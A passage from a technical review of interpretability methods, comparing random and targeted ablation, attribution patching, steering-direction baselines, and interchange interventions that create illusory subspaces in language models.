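| Balanced random masks | 100–200 | 48 | 16 | 85 | 35 |

Random masks took 26 to 51 times fewer evaluations than greedy search and 5 to 10 times fewer than single ablations, though greedy search did the most damage on every task. The 48-point drop in maths with 100 masks was larger than the average of 41 points over three random seeds. With 300 masks, the average rose to 52 points.

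The counts also seem to leave out the search for good settings. The table gives the evaluations for the best-performing settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks and three mask sizes. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than ablating each head once. The large reduction in evaluations therefore applies to someone who already knows good settings, and the best settings differed between models and tasks.

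With 100 masks that each ablate 2% of the heads, each head is switched off only about twice, so the ranking is noisy. On average, the method found only one of the two heads that damage maths most when ablated individually, and a third of the top five. It is better at finding a damaging set than at ranking its members, because two heads account for most of the damage in maths. Removing those two lowers the score by 35 points. Earlier work found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

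Across the six models, removing five heads lowered maths scores by 23 to 61 points, but lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by only 6 points. Removing heads found with one set of maths problems lowered the score on another set by 60 points. However, Bair and colleagues had excluded a few "universal" heads that many tasks depend on. Removing one of these lowered scores by 81 points in maths and 38 on the general benchmarks. This exclusion partly explains the small losses on the general benchmarks.

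The selected heads are necessary for normal performance but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, models that kept these heads but lost most of the others performed poorly. The method's sparsity assumption, that an ability depends on a few heads, apparently fails for some abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the greedy or random search methods found a small set of heads whose removal greatly lowered the model's scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

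### Predicting joint ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) had earlier fitted regressions to random ablations without assuming sparsity, a method they called component attribution via regression. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the same kind of linear model to attribute a prediction to input features or training examples.

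Without sparsity to reduce the number of ablations needed, Shah and colleagues ran 100,000 on an image classifier with 22,720 filters, removing a random 5% of the filters each time. They fitted a regression to the results and used it to predict the effects of new random sets of the same size. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of single ablations. The regression was still more accurate than the other methods when fitted to two to five times fewer ablations (20,000 to 50,000), roughly the number needed to test each filter once.

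Joint perturbation therefore made the estimates more accurate but did not reduce the number of measurements. A single ablation measures what a filter does in an intact network, while the regression estimates what it does on average when about 1,100 others are missing. The estimates were good enough to guide edits. Removing eight filters cut the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

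A linear model gives each component one effect, whatever else is missing. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX also estimate interactions. For two components, such a model has the form

output = β₀ + β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + β₁₂m₁m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are 1 for an ablated component and 0 otherwise. For a pair of backups, β₁ and β₂ can be zero while β₁₂ is large. The difficulty is the huge number of possible pairs and larger groups.

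Butler and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large group of features interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. *ProxySPEX* uses this pattern to reduce the search. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs under different masks and extracts the important interactions from the trees. In tests on input features, it needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX and reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that ignore interactions. On a question-answering task, Butler and colleagues also found interactions between attention heads, and using these let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did.

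Modelling interactions did not clearly help to find the maths heads. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX, which models interactions, with 500 evaluations on 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads it selected lowered the score by 42 points. Their own method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and found five whose removal lowered the score by 41 points. This was a small test of ProxySPEX, whose developers had used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers.

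### Attribution patching

All these methods treat the network as a black box that they can only perturb and observe. Attribution patching also uses its weights. Let M be a score computed from the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for two answers. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the activation h, which lists how fast M changes as each entry of h increases. The estimated effect of replacing h(x) with h(x′) is

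g·(h(x′) − h(x)).

Since one backward pass gives the first-order effects of all components and directions, the method works for directions too. Steering along a direction d with dose α changes M by about α(d·g), and an interchange along d changes it by about

(d·g)(d·h(x′) − d·h(x)).

In the restaurant-review network, g = (4, −3), so u·g = 0 and v·g = 5. An interchange along v with an unfavourable review moves the activation by −2, so the formula predicts that the output will fall by 10. This prediction is exact because the output is a linear function of the activation, but in a real language model the formula gives an approximation.

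Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching takes a separate run for each activation, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

They identify two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component:

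- **Saturation.** The gradient is almost zero where a function is flat, even if a larger change would leave the flat region. Suppose an attention weight follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and patching moves its input from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.02.
- **Cancellation.** A component may affect the output directly and also through later components that oppose it. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1.

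Kramár and colleagues address saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They address cancellation by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution to the gradient blocked each time, then averaging the sizes of the estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

They also compared attribution patching with random perturbation in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One alternative patched random subsets of components and estimated each component's effect as the average effect of subsets that included it minus the average effect of subsets that didn't. Others patched fixed blocks of components, or single components in random order. Each method produced a ranking, and the researchers then measured the components' true effects by patching them in ranked order. They counted all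 the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly needed the fewest, and correcting its two failures improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

Kramár and colleagues checked the gradient's ranking by patching random subsets of the components outside its top 1,024. This let them put a statistical upper limit on any effect they had missed without testing each remaining component separately.

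The exact patches are important because the gradient estimates can be far off. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components. The estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Attribution patching is therefore better suited to choosing what to patch exactly than to replacing exact patching.

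According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from curvature. If δ is the change in the activation and C is the matrix of second derivatives of M, the exact effect is

g·δ + ½δᵀCδ + smaller terms,

and attribution patching keeps only g·δ. The curvature arises mainly in the layers after the patched component, which is why corrections based on the component's own activation function fail. Comparing the sizes of the two terms shows which estimates are unreliable. Adding the curvature term in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. But each step takes a forward pass and two backward passes for a component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. For individual components, exact patching therefore seems to be the better use of computation.

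In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) combine gradient-based targeting with random sampling. They patch a random sample of components exactly, drawn evenly from those with small and large gradient-based estimates, and find the estimates' median error. If the typical estimate is 0.1 too high, they subtract 0.1 from every unchecked estimate. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Google's Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The correction works when most errors have the same sign, because one adjustment then improves many estimates.

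Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. When the researchers learned a correction for each component from earlier prompts, the error in average effects on factual questions fell by 75–79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. They project that within a few thousand prompts, the correction would save as much computation as it took to learn.

### Directions in a mouse's motor cortex

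*Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024), a neuroscience study, comes closest to directly comparing random perturbations with chosen directions. It uses recordings of 500 to 700 neurons in the motor cortex of mice. Two-photon holographic optogenetics activates chosen neurons with light while a microscope records the whole group. Researchers can't run a backward pass through a brain, so stimulation is the only way to measure these effects.

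They model the activity x at the next time step as a linear function of recent activity and recent stimulation u:

xₜ₊₁ = Σₛ (Aₛxₜ₋ₛ + Bₛuₜ₋ₛ) + v,

where s runs over the last four time steps and v is a baseline. Each matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of low rank. The diagonal part describes each neuron's effect on itself, and the low-rank part describes how neurons affect one another. For 663 neurons, a model of rank 35 predicted activity almost as well as one without any restriction on rank.

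Let H be the matrix that turns a stimulus into the total response of each neuron. If H has rank r, only r independent input directions affect the response. The expected squared error in estimating H for d neurons depends on the expression

(d − r)·tr[(VᵀSV)⁻¹] + r·tr[S⁻¹],

where the columns of V are the r input directions, S is the sum of uuᵀ over all stimuli, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term shrinks when stimuli concentrate on the r directions, and the second when they cover all directions. With d = 663 and r = 35, the first term has a weight of 628 and the second a weight of 35, so most of the stimulation should go into the 35 directions.

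An experimenter does not know those directions at the start, so the algorithm estimates H, aims half of the next stimuli at the directions found so far, spreads the other half evenly, and updates the estimate. The evenly spread half ensures that the algorithm can still find the right directions after an early mistake.

Wagenmaker and colleagues first tested the algorithm in simulation, on models fitted to the real recordings. In three of these datasets, stimulating random groups of neurons or spreading stimulation evenly took 1.5 to 2 times as many trials as the algorithm to reach the same accuracy.

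The researchers tested the algorithm on recorded brain data, not in a live experiment. Each dataset was a fixed set of about 2,000 trials in which experimenters had stimulated 100 randomly chosen groups of 10 to 20 neurons. The algorithm only chose which recorded trial to reveal next. The researchers set aside 20 of the 100 groups and tested how well the model predicted their responses. In the best cases the algorithm needed half as many trials as random selection, and in the worst it did no better. The researchers expect larger gains in live experiments, where the algorithm could design its own stimuli.

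### Choosing the next variable

Targeting can also mean choosing the variable whose manipulation will best distinguish between possible causal graphs. *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (Scherrer, Bilaniuk et al., 2021) studies this for methods that train neural networks to learn a causal graph from data. The variables are given, and the methods learn only the arrows between them.

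Their method draws a set of plausible graphs and simulates each possible intervention on all of them. It then computes

D = (variance between graphs) / (variance within graphs)

and chooses the intervention with the highest D, for which the graphs disagree most relative to the noise. In simulations with 15 variables, it recovered nearly every graph perfectly. Random targeting left an average of 7.2 wrong arrows in the densest random graphs, while active targeting left none. When every pair of variables was linked, active targeting reduced the errors from 24 to 7. On real measurements of proteins in cells, both strategies left six errors, but active targeting needed fewer samples.

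*Trust Your ∇* (Olko, Zając et al., 2022) reported much less favourable results for the targeted method of Scherrer and colleagues. The paper, which shares three authors with the earlier one, compared several strategies using a different method for learning the graph. Its random strategy visited every variable once before returning to any. Judged by errors in the final graph, this strategy was the best or comparable to the best in 22 of 24 settings, compared with 10 for the targeted method. Olko and colleagues suggest that the targeted method does worse because of errors in its approximations and in the model it uses to simulate interventions.

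One proposed method chooses the intervention expected to change the learned graph most, as measured by the gradient. With about 1,000 interventional samples, this method was the best or comparable to the best for 11 of 12 graphs, based on the average error during learning. With 3,200 samples, that was true for only 7 graphs, the same number as for random targeting. Targeting therefore helped most when data were scarce, and had little advantage over random selection with even coverage once there was more data.

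### The studies compared

| Study | What was perturbed | Choice of targets | Baseline | Saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues | Attention heads in language models | Random sets | Greedy search; single ablations | 26–51 times; 5–10 times (excluding the search for settings) | Few heads matter and effects add |
| Shah and colleagues | Mainly parts of image models | Random sets | Single ablations | Little or none, but better predictions | Effects add |
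| Butler and colleagues | Input features; attention heads | Masks, with interactions | SPEX | 10 times (input features) | Large interactions contain smaller ones |
| Kramár and colleagues | Heads and neurons in language models | Gradient, then exact patches | Random subsets, blocks and single components | Cheapest method tested | The gradient ranks effects well |
| Zhang, Zheng and Wang | Neurons and heads in language models | Gradient plus a random sample | Exact patches of the largest estimates | 17–26% less error at equal cost | Errors share a sign |
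| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Groups of neurons in mouse cortex | Estimated input directions | Random groups or trials | Up to 2 times, sometimes none | Linear, low-rank responses |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Known variables in causal graphs | Disagreement between graphs | Random variables | Fewer samples and errors | The simulated interventions are accurate |
| Olko and colleagues | Known variables in causal graphs | Expected gradient | Random variables, evenly covered | Mainly when data are scarce | The simulated interventions are accurate |

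Only Wagenmaker et al. chose perturbations according to directions in activity space, and they did so in brains. The studies of language models all compare ways of finding components, such as heads and neurons. Scherrer et al. and Olko et al. compare ways of choosing among predefined variables.

Kramár and colleagues compared random and targeted perturbation inside language models, and targeted perturbation performed better. But their targets were components, and they explicitly left the search for meaningful directions out of scope. None of these studies compares the number of runs needed to find causes in a language model using chosen directions with the number needed using random perturbation. The factor of two from mouse cortex cannot substitute for that comparison, because a researcher with access to a network's weights can use gradients to find influential directions that a neuroscientist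 has to estimate from noisy responses.

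## How language models respond to chosen and random directions

To compare chosen and random directions in a language model, researchers push an activation along a direction chosen for a concept, push it equally far along a random direction, and record how much the output changes each time. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of why some pushes work and others fail.

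### Three factors behind an effect

The last layer of a language model gives every token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Shafran and Geva measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of its tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let rᵢ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. Suppose that a small push along a direction v changes each score zᵢ by aᵢ. The first-order effect on the concept follows in three steps:

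1. Differentiating the softmax function shows that pᵢ changes by pᵢ(aᵢ − ā), where ā = Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ is the average change in score, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average.
2. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(aᵢ − ā). This is the covariance of r and a across the vocabulary, again weighted by probability.
3. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

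change in expression ≈ σ(a) × σ(r) × corr(r, a).

The first factor, capacity, is large if the push changes tokens' scores by different amounts. Raising every score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's total probability, so it approaches zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third, alignment, is positive if the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to the others and negative if it lowers them.

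For example, suppose a model can complete "The box is" with only three tokens, "green", "blue" and "red", listed in that order in the table below. The concept is green, and the last column gives the change in the probability of "green" per unit of dose.

| Case | Probabilities | Score changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective push | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 3, 2, 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
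| Low capacity | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.032 |
| Green very unlikely | 0.002, 0.499, 0.499 | 3, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| Poor alignment | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 3, 0 | 1.36 | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

At a dose of 0.1, the formula predicts that the first push will raise the probability of "green" by 0.032, and the exact softmax calculation gives 0.033. In the last row, the score of "green" rises, but its probability falls because the score of "blue" rises more. The factors are not fully separate. In the third row, the score changes are the same as in the first, but alignment falls along with responsiveness because both depend on the probabilities.

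### Sensitivity in four models

Shafran and Geva tested these factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Another language model completed 304 openings like "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once in an ordinary way. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on these texts and computed a difference of means, the average activation on the concept texts minus the average on the ordinary ones. They counted a token as belonging to a concept if it appeared in the concept's training texts but not in the ordinary ones. With only 243 training texts of each kind, these token lists probably include many unrelated words, which makes the measure of expression noisy.

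Capacity predicted how much a push would change the output. The theory predicts that a push of dose α will change the output by about ½α²σ(a)² in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The measured changes closely followed this prediction along 64 random directions.

Most of the capacity lay in a few directions. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the squared capacities along the perpendicular axes that best separate sensitive directions from insensitive ones. The effective number of sensitive directions is then

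(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals 5 if five axes are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect. The median was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, in activation spaces of 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. It was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones. This is close to the low-rank structure that would let an experimenter map a layer's responses with a few random pushes. However, the sensitive directions vary between contexts, so a map made for one prompt may not work for another.

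Differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probes had 38% more. These margins are small compared with what is possible. In Mistral, the most sensitive direction in a typical context has at least about 12 times (√(4,096/30)) the capacity of a typical random direction. This is because the largest λ is at least the total of all the λs divided by the effective number of directions, while a random direction in d dimensions gets on average the total divided by d. A direction that represents a concept well can still be far from the directions that most affect the output.

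While the text stayed fluent, pushing the model along a direction mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely. When the average fluency score was at least 0.8 out of 1, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions showed a similar pattern, so it seems to come mainly from the context. This limit is fairly loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

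Shafran and Geva tested how the factors combine by steering with differences of means at one of the last eight tokens in each of 16,000 passages of web text. They sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter, and compared each group with the cases where all three were high. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering toward a concept suppressed that concept. When all three factors were low, the effect was practically zero.

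For very small pushes, these results would follow from the formula alone. The experiment adds evidence that the formula still holds for pushes large enough to steer the model. The formula also helps to choose where to steer. When Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of token positions with the highest predicted effect, they got better results than when they steered random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average.

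### Choosing a fair random direction

If adding a random vector of equal length changes the output as much as adding the chosen one, the change is no evidence that the chosen direction represents the concept. But the usual random vector is isotropic (equally likely to point anywhere), while real activations vary much more along some axes than others. For example, if activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of 99 others, the first axis accounts for an average of 1% of an isotropic vector's squared length, but about half (100/199) of the expected squared length of the difference between two randomly drawn activations. If later layers respond mainly to the axes along which activations vary, almost any direction computed from activations will change the output more than an isotropic one, whether or not it represents a concept.

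Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that whether a direction's effect looks unusually large depends on which random directions it is compared with. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output far more than moving equally far in an isotropic random direction, which researchers considered pathological. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between them as the random direction. These covariance-matched directions affected the output more than isotropic ones, and the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusual by comparison. In layer 6 of GPT-2, reconstruction errors and covariance-matched directions had nearly the same effect, though the match was worse in some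 other layers.

They also corrected an earlier covariance-matched baseline, in which the random direction pointed from the original activation toward an artificial one. Moving that way partly removes the original activation, which itself has a large effect, so the baseline was too strong. The directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries all affected the output more than isotropic vectors did, but only some affected it more than the corrected covariance-matched vectors. Directions from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation had stronger effects.

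Covariance does not explain all of the sensitivity. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured first-order effects on GPT-2's prediction error. From layer 3 onward, differences between real activations had significantly larger effects than both isotropic and covariance-matched directions. Lee and Heimersheim had found that real and covariance-matched directions had similar effects, but they used larger pushes and measured a different output. Olmo and colleagues also found that pushes of equal length differed in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on direction.

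Equal length is therefore a poor way to equalise doses. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead adjust each push until it causes the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. In terms of the three factors, this roughly equalises dose times capacity, so the remaining differences come mainly from alignment. They tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth, in Qwen3-14B. It changed the score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

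| Random directions | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested direction | 95th percentile of effects | Number with a larger effect than the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Within the eight axes of greatest variation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Average of example pairs with random signs | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The tested direction is an average of differences between paired examples, and the last baseline reverses each difference with a probability of one half before averaging. The tested direction failed this comparison at the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but all four random directions that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. If the pairs differ mainly along one line, reversing some of the differences still leaves an average near that line. This baseline therefore often includes directions close to the tested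 one, so failing to beat it is weak evidence that the tested direction is unspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the random directions align with the tested one.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared chosen directions with three baselines for seven behaviours in four models: directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions with an equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The chosen directions did substantially better than all three, so the success of steering is not just an effect of disturbing the model.

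Adding a random vector can still have an effect that looks meaningful. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that control which language a model writes in. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English toward Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. But in some larger Qwen models, random vectors also shifted the output substantially toward English.

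One possible explanation is that these models tend to fall back on English when disturbed. In all eight comparisons involving English, steering toward it also worked over a wider range of layers and doses than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 83% of attempts to steer toward English succeeded without severe repetition, compared with 7% toward Chinese. Part of the success toward English may therefore come from the disturbance, so an experimenter needs to subtract the shift that random vectors cause in the same model and direction.

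### Searching for influential directions without labels

Choosing a direction for a concept requires knowing which concept to look for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for influential directions without labels. They add a vector θ at an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the goal is to maximise

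Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where hₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t when the vector is present, and R fixes the vector's length. If R were tiny, the solution would be the direction with the largest first-order effect on the later layer. At the lengths they use, the response is no longer linear, and different random starting points lead to different vectors. Requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones makes the results more varied.

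If the vector's length, R, is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most examples tried, an intermediate length gave fluent text with different behaviour. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt in Qwen-1.8B, made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length usually just made the model rephrase its normal answer, if they changed anything. That comparison was subjective, not measured, and most of the 32 vectors from a search on a larger model also produced only rephrasings. The search can find an influential direction without anyone naming a concept first, but someone still has to read the outputs to work out what the direction does.

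A successor called deep causal transcoding finds many directions at once by fitting a formula to the model's responses. As *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes it, the formula predicts that a push θ will change the later layer by

Σₗ αₗ(exp(vₗ·θ) − 1)uₗ.

Each term connects an input direction vₗ at the early layer to an output direction uₗ at the later one, with strength αₗ. The terms are a step toward a causal diagram whose variables are directions. The exponential makes the response lopsided in a way that no linear map could reproduce. Moving by 2 along vₗ multiplies αₗuₗ by 6.4, while moving by −2 multiplies it by −0.86.

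Many different directions can have similar effects on a model. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started from one of Mack and Turner's vectors and found hundreds of others, all perpendicular to each other, with similar effects. A single sensitive direction could hardly explain this to first order, because the squared cosines between it and 800 perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is at most about 1/√800, or 0.035. Either many separate mechanisms produce the same behaviour, or the added vectors were large enough for a small overlap to be sufficient.

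Some behaviours may not correspond to any direction. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 sets of small weight changes, without labels, to make a Qwen model behave differently. Only five matched a linear vector that a person could interpret and use for steering.

### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between directions that detect a concept and directions that change the related behaviour. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things, but the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

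The difference of means between the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the effect needed to prevent made-up answers. Galeone and colleagues built another direction from the output weights of words that typically begin a refusal, and its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06. They also built a detector from the output weights of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12. Steering with that detector reduced made-up answers only to about 40%.

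Gemma normally puts code fences around JSON data. The direction from the output weight of a code fence to that of an opening brace indicated which format the model was about to use. Adding this direction at only 0.6% of the activation's length removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions of equal length removed them.

Galeone and colleagues show that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict whether steering will work. A detector for format that they computed from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled format. Many different directions can separate the same examples, so there is no single detecting direction to compare with the steering direction. The two cases differed in how well the direction that changed the behaviour worked as a detector. The format direction detected format almost perfectly,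 while the refusal direction was only a moderately good detector of invented things.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detector by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, steering with the rotated detector raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, the unrotated detector led to 85% refusals and the rotated one to 90%, a difference of one question, so the evidence that the rotation itself helped is weak.

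A larger comparison also suggests that how easily a behaviour can be detected is a poor predictor of how well it can be steered. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the distance in activation space between positive and negative examples of each of 50 behaviours. This distance explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

Shafran and Geva tried to narrow the gap by training probes only within the 128 directions of greatest average capacity for each concept. These "causal probes" improved on the median steering score of ordinary probes, which combines concept expression and fluency, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore rely partly on directions that help to classify examples but hardly affect the output. Differences of means often steered about as well as causal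 probes and take much less computation.

### The same direction in different contexts

A direction that steers well on average can still fail on particular prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that steering effects vary between prompts and are unreliable for many behaviours. One possible explanation is that the best direction for a concept depends on the context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most efficiently promote a concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more similar, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction taken from one context had less than 10% of the best possible alignment in another context in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

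The effect of steering also depends on its position in the prompt. Shafran and Geva steered toward green at each word of "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measured the probability that the model would answer "green". The last word had the highest capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at "green" had 3.2 times the first-order effect of steering at the last word, although it was seven tokens away from the answer.

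Changing the answer format can remove a steering effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with the same five random vectors under several answer formats. The steering directions' standardised advantage over the random vectors averaged 4.94 in the original format and zero with the answer labels reversed. An experimenter who used only the original format would have concluded that the directions controlled the behaviour, but their effect depended on how the labels matched the answers.

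The effect of a direction on an output can depend on the rest of the activation, so a causal arrow from the direction to the output needs a context. A structural causal model can represent this dependence by making the output a function of both, but a single average effect hides it. For example, if pushing the activation along a direction raises a concept's probability by 0.1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the direction matters on every prompt. Raj found that the cosine between the directions for two behaviours only modestly predicted whether steering one would change the other.

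Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, show how specific an effective direction can be. They rewrote multiple-choice questions without intending to change their meaning and found cases where the rewrite made Qwen3-32B answer wrongly. For each case, they took as the direction the difference between one attention component's outputs on the original and rewritten questions, and used it to correct the run on the rewritten question. This repaired 16 of 37 failures, while random directions of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts. Directions from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 in 148, so a question's own direction carried more information than which letter was correct. They computed a new direction for each order of the answer options, and the failures also depended on that order. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure,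 28 did so in only one of the four orders tested, and none in all four.

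## When the intervention itself produces the effect

Exchanging only part of an activation can create a mixture that no input would produce, and this mixture can change the output through a pathway that no ordinary input activates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can make a direction appear to carry a concept when it does not.

### A direction made from two unrelated parts

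An interchange along a direction d changes the output only if the two activations differ along d and the output responds to movement along d. Makelov and colleagues point out that d can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, which they call disconnected and dormant. Activations differ along the disconnected direction, a, but nothing downstream depends on it. The output depends on the dormant direction, b, but all inputs give the same value along it. An interchange along a or b alone has no effect, but one along (a + b)/√2 does, because the difference along a determines how far the activation moves, and this move also shifts it along b.

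Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Here is what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Exchanged | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
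| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The third neuron normally carries the signal. The interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces the same output by setting the second neuron to 2, although that neuron is 0 for every input. An experimenter who recorded only the outputs could not tell the two interventions apart.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. The model completed sentences that name two people and have one of them give something to the other, like the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. The right answer is the name that the sentence does not repeat. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The 3,072 neurons in layer 8's feed-forward block seemed to contribute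 little. They write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity cannot affect the output.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find two directions that would make the model favour the repeated name, one in these neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's normal preference for the right name each interchange removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

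| Exchanged | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, calling a part "disconnected" means only that it does not directly affect where three of the heads that copy names attend.

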